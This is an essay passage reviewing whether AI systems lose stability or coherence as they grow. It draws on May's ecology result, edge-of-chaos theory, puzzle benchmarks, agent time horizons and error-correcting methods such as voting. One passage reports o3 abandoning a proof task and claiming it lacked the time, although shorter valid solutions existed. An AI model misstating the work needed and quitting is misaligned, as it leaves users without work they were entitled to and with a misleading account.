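*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extends the result to parts that return to equilibrium at some other rate, d. The condition becomes σ√(nC) < d, so doubling the rate of return allows four times as many parts, or 444 in the example. The paper also replaces the random links with particular relationships between species. Predation stabilises the system, because a gain for the predator is a loss for its prey. If each predator and its prey affect each other strongly enough, the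 network can be arbitrarily large and complex and still be stable. Cooperation and competition destabilise the system. Giving the predator-prey networks the structure of a realistic food web also made them less likely to be stable.

The criterion depends on size only through the product nC, the average number of links into each part, which is ten in the stable example. A system with a million parts and ten links of the same strength into each one has the same value, 0.95. Growth leads to instability only if the parts also gain links and the links don't weaken enough to compensate.

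A system that is unstable in May's sense may still work well. His criterion concerns small disturbances around one equilibrium, and a system that leaves that equilibrium may settle into another, cycle, or fluctuate within narrow limits. A language model writing an essay has no equilibrium to return to, and the nearest equivalent would be a model that writes the same word forever.

### The edge of chaos in neural networks

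Before training, a neural network is also a large set of randomly connected parts, and May's expression applies to it almost directly. Suppose two slightly different inputs pass through a network in which each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs. Each layer multiplies the difference between them by about σ√(nC), where n is the number of neurons in a layer, C is the share of possible connections that exist, and σ is the typical size of a weight.

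Over many layers, a small departure from 1 has a large effect. A factor of 0.95 leaves only 0.6 per cent of the difference between two inputs after 100 layers, so the network barely distinguishes them. Researchers call this the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, a factor of 1.05 makes the difference about 130 times larger over the same 100 layers, and nearly identical inputs can lead to unrelated outputs. The boundary between the two phases is called the edge of chaos. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), a network that starts at this edge preserves differences through any number of layers. It also preserves gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, so developers can train very deep networks without other stabilising techniques.

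Real neurons respond nonlinearly, which changes the calculation. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the standard equation for very wide networks. If q is the average squared signal in one layer, then in the next layer it is

σ_w² × average of h(√q × z)² + σ_b²

where h is the neuron's response, z is a random number from a standard bell curve, σ_w² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of neurons, and σ_b² is the variance of the constant added to each neuron's input. The signal quickly settles at a steady strength. A similar equation tracks how alike two inputs remain, and the edge of chaos is where its behaviour switches. In a network of limited width, the averages fluctuate, and the true edge lies at a somewhat larger weight variance than the equation predicts.

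A network can grow without moving closer to chaos. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) uses weights with variance J²/N in a network of N neurons, so their standard deviation, σ, is J/√N. May's expression for a fully connected network, σ√N, then equals J at any size. If J is 0.95, the typical weight is 0.095 with 100 neurons and 0.0095 with 10,000, and both networks are equally far from the edge of chaos. Size causes instability in May's result because he held σ fixed, which developers normally don't do. But training changes the initial weights, so a network that starts out stable may not remain stable.

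A much bolder claim is that complex systems in general compute best at the edge of chaos and evolve towards it. Some of the evidence came from an experiment on cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran a similar experiment, got very different results, and suggest that the original interpretation was wrong. *The Edge of Chaos*, a sceptical online notebook, adds that evolution favours useful actions, not information flow for its own sake. For example, a bacterium needs to digest lactose when there is nothing else to eat, wherever its chemistry lies between order and chaos. The edge of chaos is well established as a guide to setting initial weights, but there is no good reason to treat it as a general limit on intelligence.

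### Chaos in trained models

In a chaotic system such as the weather, the distance between nearby states grows on average roughly as e^(λt) over time t, where the rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) looked for such growth in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made tiny changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt, and had it always choose the most likely token so that chance played no part. The altered and unaltered versions usually wrote identical text at first. Eventually the internal difference changed one token, and the texts quickly diverged. The distance grew in jumps, so exponential curves generally fitted it poorly.

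Jaca and colleagues also measured the parts of the network separately. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token by itself, can both enlarge a small difference. Normalisation, which rescales signals to a standard size, counteracts this. Across the network, a small difference grew in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank near the end.

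One of their measurements resembles May's result. The most that attention could stretch a difference grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so a longer text increases the potential for instability even if the model stays the same size. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) treats stretching at individual steps as necessary for chaos but not sufficient, because later steps can undo it. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer can double a difference, but the two together leave every distance unchanged.

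*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found a related pattern in small models from the Pythia family. Training made each layer stretch differences more, while the directions of greatest stretching in successive layers became less aligned. Training also makes these models good at predicting text, so more stretching per layer can accompany greater capability. Likewise, *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a small language model with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.2 that predicted unseen text nearly as well as a somewhat larger GPT-2 model.

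A model can be sensitive to small changes and still reason coherently. For example, changing one word in a prompt might lead it to a different but valid proof. Too much stability can also be a fault. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid found that larger models have more trouble escaping these loops. Escaping one takes a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. GPT-2 and the Pythia models wrote coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, repeating themselves below it and producing nonsense above it.

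### A simulated collapse

*Over the Edge of Chaos?* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI progress. It suggests that AI systems may have a critical level of complexity beyond which performance stalls or becomes erratic. The evidence is a simulation that contains no AI model. The simulation represents each benchmark by an agent, a separate piece of the program whose state is a score P between 0 and 1. The average score, C, stands for the complexity of the system.

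Each score starts at a random value between 0 and 0.7. While C is below 0.8, the program updates each score by the rule

new P = P + gain/(1 + P)

where the gain is a random number with an average between 0 and 0.05. Dividing by 1 + P slows progress as the score rises. With an average gain of 0.03, for example, a score of 0.5 rises by about 0.02 per step. Once C passes 0.8, the program uses a different rule:

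new P = P + noise × volatility

The noise averages zero, and the program cuts off any score that goes below 0 or above 1.

The instability therefore comes from the second rule. Below the threshold the scores tend to rise, and above it the program replaces that tendency with random movement, so steady progress has to end. The same thing would happen at a threshold of 0.6 or 0.95, and it would never happen without a threshold. Susnjak and colleagues say that they chose 0.8 arbitrarily to trigger the volatility. The second rule would also be enough to explain a falling average, because a score of 0.9 has much more room to fall than to rise before the program cuts it off.

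They describe the volatility in two ways. In their theory it is e^(1 + x), where x is the fraction by which C exceeds the threshold. This gives 2.7 just above the threshold and 3.5 when every score is perfect. In their account of the simulations, each agent has its own fixed volatility between 0 and 1. In that case, the noise begins when complexity crosses the threshold but does not grow as complexity increases further.

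May's systems become unstable because their parts affect one another. In the simulation, an agent's score depends on the others only through the average that triggers the change of rule. Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that treating capabilities as independent oversimplifies them. This assumption is also awkward for their thesis, because it makes a system with more parts steadier. When they ran the simulation with 2, 5, 10 and 20 benchmarks, the overall score fluctuated less when there were more of them. Independent fluctuations partly cancel in an average, so the score should vary about a third as much with 20 benchmarks as with two.

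They also built a detector for the transition. It tracks how quickly the spread of the scores is changing and raises an alarm when that rate passes a limit. They tuned the limit on one set of simulations and tested it on another, counting an alarm as correct if it came within ten steps after the crossing.

| Benchmarks | Correct detections in tuning, % | Correct detections in testing, % |
|---|---|---|
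| 2 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| 20 | 96.4 | 95.5 |

These percentages measure how well the detector finds a rule change that the programmers built in. Every simulation crossed the threshold, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a system that never crosses one. In a real AI system, nobody would know when it crossed the threshold, so there would be nothing to tune the detector on.

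A deeper problem is that benchmark scores, used here to stand for complexity, depend on the difficulty of the test as well as on the system. A pocket calculator scores 100 per cent on an arithmetic test, which would put it well past the threshold. Replacing a hard benchmark with an easy one would raise a system's "complexity" without changing the system. Leading language models already score above 0.8 on many benchmarks, but because the threshold is arbitrary, their success or failure at those scores would be little evidence for or against the theory.

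Susnjak and colleagues themselves think current language models are more likely to plateau than to cross the threshold. Their reasons include a shortage of good text and the models' lack of real reasoning and planning. They also argue that a model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token however hard the task is, although developers have since trained models to write longer chains of reasoning for harder problems. If anything, these reasons imply that the models are too simple rather than too complex.

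In the journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) compare their detector with two established methods. One adds up departures from the expected value until the total passes a limit, and the other uses Lyapunov exponents. This is an improvement in detecting instability, but the abstract still presents the critical transitions as simulated and uses benchmark performance as the stand-in for complexity. The abstract also connects the simulations to the "jagged frontier", the tendency of language models to do well on some tasks and badly on others that seem no harder. That unevenness is real, but it is a difference between tasks at one time, not a decline as a system becomes more complex.

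### Claims that coherence must fail

Two other writers have argued for such a limit without using a simulation. In *The Recursive Coherence Principle*, Williams (2025) claims that any reasoning system must lose coherence as it grows unless it contains a structure he proposes, the "Functional Model of Intelligence". Reasoning is coherent, in his sense, if each step preserves the meaning of the concepts involved. He compares coherence to a conserved quantity in physics, such as energy.

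This argument has the same weakness as the comparison with perpetual motion, because Williams doesn't measure coherence. He cites false statements and contradictions in language models' output as symptoms of collapse, but small models produce these too. To support his principle, these errors would have to become more common as models grow. He also makes coherence part of the definition of intelligence, so an incoherent system is unintelligent by definition. And if his model did preserve coherence at any scale, as he claims, complexity would not set a ceiling for systems that used it.

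Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, raises a different possibility, which he calls the complexity conundrum. More intelligence may require a more complex brain or program, and that complexity may always exceed what the intelligence can understand. No system could then understand its own design, and Gros suggests that this would rule out runaway self-improvement. He describes the idea as "handwaving" and notes that people could still build human-level AI by trial and error or by copying the brain. An AI system could use the same methods to improve itself. Developers already train language models whose inner workings they understand only in part, so improving a system does not require fully understanding it.

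### Why complex systems can stay stable

The connections in May's model are random, but engineers test their designs and add parts that counteract instability. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) compares three versions of a GPT-2 model that differ in design but are nearly the same size, at about 124 million parameters. One has the usual normalisation, one has none, and one normalises only the inputs that determine how strongly attention connects one token to another. The comparison suggests that the main source of instability is attention's sensitivity rather than signals that grow too large.

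Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, gave a more general reason in 1962. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run, and if a customer interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker finishes about one watch in every 23,000 attempts. The second completes about nine in ten units at the first attempt, and when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

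Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within their own unit and weakly with the rest of the system. A fault in such a system tends to stay where it began. He argued that complex systems in nature often have this structure because evolution can build on stable units.

May noticed the same advantage in his own model. In one example, 12 species have 15 per cent of the possible links between them. The system is almost never stable if the links are placed at random, but it is stable about 35 per cent of the time if the same number of links lie within three separate groups of four species.

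The groups do not have to be completely separate. For a random system of this kind to be stable, the squared strengths of all the links into a part must add up to less than 1. If each part has five links of strength 0.3 within its group and 20 links of strength 0.05 to parts elsewhere, the sum is 5 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.0025, or 0.5. Adding more groups does not change this sum, so the system is stable however many groups it has.

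A transformer may not be nearly decomposable, because attention can connect each token to every earlier one. But developers can impose near decomposability from outside by dividing a job among several copies of a model that exchange only short summaries. Mistakes can still spread through the summaries, and some jobs do not divide well. Writing a novel whose chapters depend closely on one another would benefit less from this approach than translating a thousand separate documents.

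### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Even when every part sometimes fails, the whole can be far more reliable than its parts. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build such machines by duplicating components and taking majority votes. If three components perform the same calculation and each is wrong with probability p, then the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

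The first term covers the cases where exactly two components fail, and the second covers the case where all three do. If each component is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 0.0298 per cent of the time. Voting therefore reduces the error rate about 34-fold for three times the work, plus the work of taking the vote.

The difference matters most in long tasks. A system with a 1 per cent error rate per step has about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. With three-way voting at every step, the chance rises to 74 per cent. Three groups of three, with a final vote among their answers, would reduce the error rate per step to less than one in three million. A longer chain of steps therefore need not be less reliable, provided the system keeps correcting its errors.

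Voting works only if the components are right more often than wrong. If three components are each wrong 60 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it makes errors 1 per cent of the time, voting brings no improvement, which is why von Neumann duplicated the voting devices too. His method works as long as the basic error rate is low enough.

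Independence of errors is the hardest condition for language models to meet, because copies of a model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that all three share a fifth of those errors while the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong about 0.22 per cent of the time, so voting reduces errors less than fivefold. Using different models, or a program that checks the answer, would help more. Like repeated attempts, voting also works poorly for tasks such as writing a business strategy, which have no single answer to vote on.

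Von Neumann's result rules out the claim that a system of fallible parts must become less reliable as it grows, but it does not show that a language model has enough error correction of the right kind. Reliability also requires computation, so a growing system might use an increasing share of its resources to check itself, which would slow progress without causing a collapse.

### What a test would have to measure

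A test of complexity collapse needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on performance. Parameters, layers, tokens of context and the number of cooperating copies are all easy to count but could have different effects. For example, under the usual scaling of weights, adding neurons leaves May's expression unchanged, while a longer text increases the stretching that attention can produce. Someone who predicts a collapse should therefore say which quantity causes it and roughly where the threshold lies.

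Researchers also need a separate measure of instability, such as how quickly a small change in the input grows, or how often a model contradicts itself when they rephrase a question. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scored how stable the beliefs of 12 models were and found no consistent relation to the number of parameters or layers. These models also differed in their training, which could hide a trend. A better comparison would use models of several sizes from one family, each trained by the same method with enough data for its size. Farid's results suggest choosing the best temperature separately for each model, because a single setting could push one into repetition and another into nonsense.

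If models collapsed beyond a certain size, instability would rise and performance would fall past that point. Suppose that in models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, each layer multiplied a small difference by an average of 0.97, 1.00 and 1.03 respectively, and that the largest model did worse than the middle one. This would suggest collapse, but a badly chosen training setting could produce the same pattern. Researchers would then have to reduce the instability directly, for example with stronger normalisation, while keeping the data and computation the same. If performance did not recover, the instability was probably not the cause of the decline. If it did recover, the threshold was real, but engineers could move it. For complexity to set a ceiling, every such remedy would have to fail or remove more capability than it restored.

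## Whether language models lose coherence as they grow and as tasks get harder

The claim that larger language models are less coherent than smaller ones is easy to confuse with the claim that any given model becomes less coherent as its task gets longer or harder. Complexity collapse is a conjecture about growing systems, so only the claim about size would support it directly. Most of the experiments vary the task rather than the size of the model. A model that fails on long tasks has a limit, but if larger and newer models fail later, growth is raising that limit.

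### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps. At 99.99 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means writing one token at a time.

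The same arithmetic also supports a more optimistic reading, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out. The number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s is

ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step, % | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99 | 69 |
| 99.9 | 693 |
| 99.99 | 6,931 |

Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task that a model can finish grows exponentially.

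The formula p^n assumes that models never correct their mistakes, but recent models sometimes do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with models that answer more directly. On tests that reward step-by-step work, the reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. But on LogiQA2, which depends more on recognising patterns, the direct models recovered more often and scored higher. So p^n underestimates reliability on the kinds of work where correction helps.

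### The half-life of an agent

METR bases its time horizons on tests of agents, which are language models that can take actions, such as running code, in pursuit of a goal. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

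This half-life model implies that the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is fairly close. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, while the model predicts about three times shorter. Humans fit the model worse. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts that they would complete only 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks. They actually completed more than 20 per cent.

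Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a formula that lets the failure rate change:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the overall failure rate and κ sets how that rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has lasted. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. A value of 0.37 predicts that humans complete 22 per cent of 12-hour tasks, which matches the data. An agent with the same half-life and a κ of 0.6 would complete only 9 per cent.

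Hamilton's result persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant half-life in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton also found that more powerful models had much lower failure rates overall, but that κ, which describes how failures are spread over a task, showed no clear relation to model size. Hamilton cautions that the data are thin, and the formula fits no better than the S-shaped curve that METR uses. The two curves differ greatly at high reliability, where Ord notes that one gives a 99 per cent horizon a twentieth as long as the other's.

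Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can also make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works, a problem Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 47 per cent on one-hour tasks and 44 per cent on two-hour tasks. The curve drops steeply and then flattens because the easier tasks make up more of the successes at greater lengths, even though the agent's failure rate is constant within every task.

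*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish between these explanations, and uses repeated runs instead. If the failure rate within a task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, starting twice is riskier, so the chance that both short runs succeed should be lower than the chance that the long run does.

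The leading models in METR's earlier data showed the opposite. By Zhao's median estimate, two runs of a one-hour task both succeeded about as often as one run of a 79-minute task, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. But the estimate assumes that separate runs fail independently and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. In the later data, the effect is no longer clear if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people. Zhao adds that a task's difficulty for an agent might grow faster than the time the task takes a human. Researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to settle the question.

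### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be an error in carrying out the steps.

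All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters), had the wrong total in more than half of its attempts. Larger models kept the total correct for longer than smaller ones from the same family, and the benefit of size did not seem to be shrinking.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which the p^n formula does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a program trained to continue text, because another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a record full of wrong sums.

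Increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of these large models. By one comparison, their accuracy fell more than that of small models, which is the closest these experiments come to showing a weakness that grows with scale.

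Training models to reason before answering stopped their earlier mistakes from lowering their later accuracy. Versions of Qwen3 that think first were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that do not think first, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers was not enough.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably do more than six without it, while GPT-5 used it to do 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But addition is an easy case, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them in any order. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient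 for long real-world work.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence for a collapse comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
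- Checker Jumping. The player swaps n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing. The player ferries n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World. The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without long reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while long reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real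 difference.

Accumulating errors could produce much of the Tower of Hanoi result, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got 99 per cent of moves right would solve the puzzle 73 per cent of the time with five disks, 28 per cent with seven, 8 per cent with eight and 0.003 per cent with ten. The success rate appears to collapse as disks are added, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

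Other results do not fit that explanation. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move after more than 100 moves, but with 12 disks it made one before the 50th, so larger puzzles sometimes reduced its accuracy from the start. The models also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. If they had been 99 per cent accurate on each move, they would have solved it about nine times in ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because examples are rare on the web.

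### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in the River Crossing test. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks requires some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When asked instead to write a short program that prints the solution, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

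In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and all towers with more than 12 disks. Their main finding still held because the collapse happens at smaller sizes. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have for output. That may explain some short answers, but it cannot explain illegal moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the model still collapsed.

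The disagreement about programs is partly about what to measure. Writing a correct program shows that a model knows the method, while listing the moves tests whether it can follow the method without mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues exclude outside tools because they want to test the model's own reasoning. But the program matters more for a ceiling on capability, because a system that can write and run code can solve the 15-disk puzzle even if its model would do badly at listing the moves itself.

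Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output length as the cause, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. A three-person boat leaves very few valid sequences of crossings, while a four-person boat makes the puzzle easy for any number of pairs. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, which makes it hard to define the complexity at which reasoning is supposed to collapse.

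### Tests on newer models

Sharp drops in accuracy still occur in newer models. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on five puzzles of each kind at four levels of difficulty. In Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved all five at each of the three easier levels and none at the hardest. The fall in effort that Apple reported was less consistent. Between the two hardest levels, average output fell from about 40,000 tokens to 22,000 in Dominosa but rose from 14,000 to 40,000 in Keen.

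Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent beyond some threshold, and infer that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But they define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point. They also give the probability of solving Tower of Hanoi with n disks as p^(2^n − 1), where p is the chance of getting each move right. This probability drops sharply as disks are added, even if p stays the same. A sharp drop is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons.

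The point at which accuracy drops has been moving quickly to harder problems, which matters more for a ceiling than the drop itself. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured accuracy on logical proofs of increasing length. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40 per cent on the longest problems. Gemini 3.1 declined only gently and remained nearly perfect by one measure. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5, which is strong in other respects, did poorly even on very short problems.

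*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports a faster change. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 very hard Sudokus, 200 Snowflake puzzles and 200 large mazes they were given. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 per cent of the Sudokus, all of the Snowflake puzzles and 26 per cent of the mazes. The later test used only 50 puzzles of each kind, so the comparison is not exact, but the zero scores in April clearly did not mark a permanent limit.

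In many of the remaining failures, the model never gave an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 23 Sudokus, and on 14 of them it reached the output limit first. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) similarly found that 35 per cent of requests to GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting timed out or hit another technical error before returning anything. Such failures limit what users can get from a model, but longer time limits and better infrastructure could reduce them.

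A model can also stop early because it overestimates how much work a task requires. In the proof test, o3 wrote that one solution would take several hundred lines and that it did not have enough time. Two other models wrote valid solutions in 62 and 74 lines. Lawsen's idea that models stop early is plausible here, but stopping was not a sensible decision.

### A million steps without an error

Tower of Hanoi also provided the clearest demonstration that a system can complete a long task reliably even when its individual steps are unreliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone would have to average fewer than one error per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving it.

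MAKER divides the puzzle into single moves and gives each one to a separate agent. It samples several answers for each move and, in one version, accepts the first answer to receive three votes. If each answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, this rule would accept a wrong move about once in 100 million moves. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, and the system finished without an error.

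The errors were not fully independent. A few moves needed far more rounds than the rest, which suggests that the agents shared a tendency to get them wrong. MAKER reduces this problem with a filter called red-flagging. Voting after every move also matters. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote in their tests, models could carry out only slightly longer tasks.

Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. People know the best strategy in advance, each move has one correct answer, and agents can choose it from the current position alone. They don't need to see earlier moves, so earlier mistakes can't influence them. Most long projects lack these features. For example, a programmer may discover halfway through that the original plan was wrong, and voting on the next line of code would not reveal that.

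Isolating the steps has another drawback, which *LEAD* (2026) calls the "no-recovery bottleneck". It compares models that keep the whole history of a puzzle in view with models that see only the current state and choose one move. The isolated models cannot continue a pattern of past errors, but they also cannot look back to find where the solution went wrong. The million-step result shows that language models do not have to fail at long tasks, but it leaves open how well they can do tasks that nobody has already broken into steps.

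### Groups of agents

Dividing work among agents can cause a loss of coherence. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro try to solve Tower of Hanoi together, taking turns to propose the next few moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks, whereas a single copy working in stages began to struggle at eight. The pair rarely broke the rules, but in most trials they moved disks back and forth indefinitely without solving the puzzle.

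*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) studied coordination in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that work independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents that communicate directly with one another, and a mixture of these. The result depended on how well the group suited the task, and a poor match made performance worse. Average performance rose steadily with the capability of the underlying models under all five arrangements. Better models were not harder to coordinate within the range tested.

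The work of coordinating agents can grow quickly with their number. If every agent communicates with every other, eight agents have 28 pairs to coordinate and 16 have 120. Fred Brooks described the same problem among programmers in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications and used the fewest tokens per agent when there were about eight agents. Each agent added beyond that made the whole group less efficient.

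That experiment measured tokens, not the quality of the applications, so it shows that token use rose but not that quality collapsed. The best number of agents would also depend on the task and how the agents communicate. A coordinator that passes on short summaries, for example, needs only one link to each agent. These losses limit how much a developer can gain by adding agents, but the developer can always go back to a smaller group.

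### Whether larger models are less stable

Size has most obviously caused instability during training. In 2022 Google reported that the loss of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, jumped about 20 times during training. Engineers restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. The same batches caused no jumps when training started from a different saved copy, so the text alone did not cause them.

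Researchers later found that jumps can occur when attention scores, which set how strongly tokens affect one another, grow too large. They reproduced the problem in much smaller models by adjusting the parameters in bigger steps, and prevented it by normalising the signals used to compute the scores. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, without any jumps, using a method that limits the scores. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so it differs from PaLM in more than size. Still, training became more stable as engineers learned what caused the jumps, even though models kept growing.

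*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether finished models become less coherent as they grow more capable. It builds on a theory that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, according to which more intelligent entities tend to behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. To measure this, the paper divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time has high bias. Variance is the inconsistent part, and it is high when the model picks different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

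The paper reports that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted, even after controlling for task difficulty. The effect of size on real models varied between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several. In an artificial test environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew.

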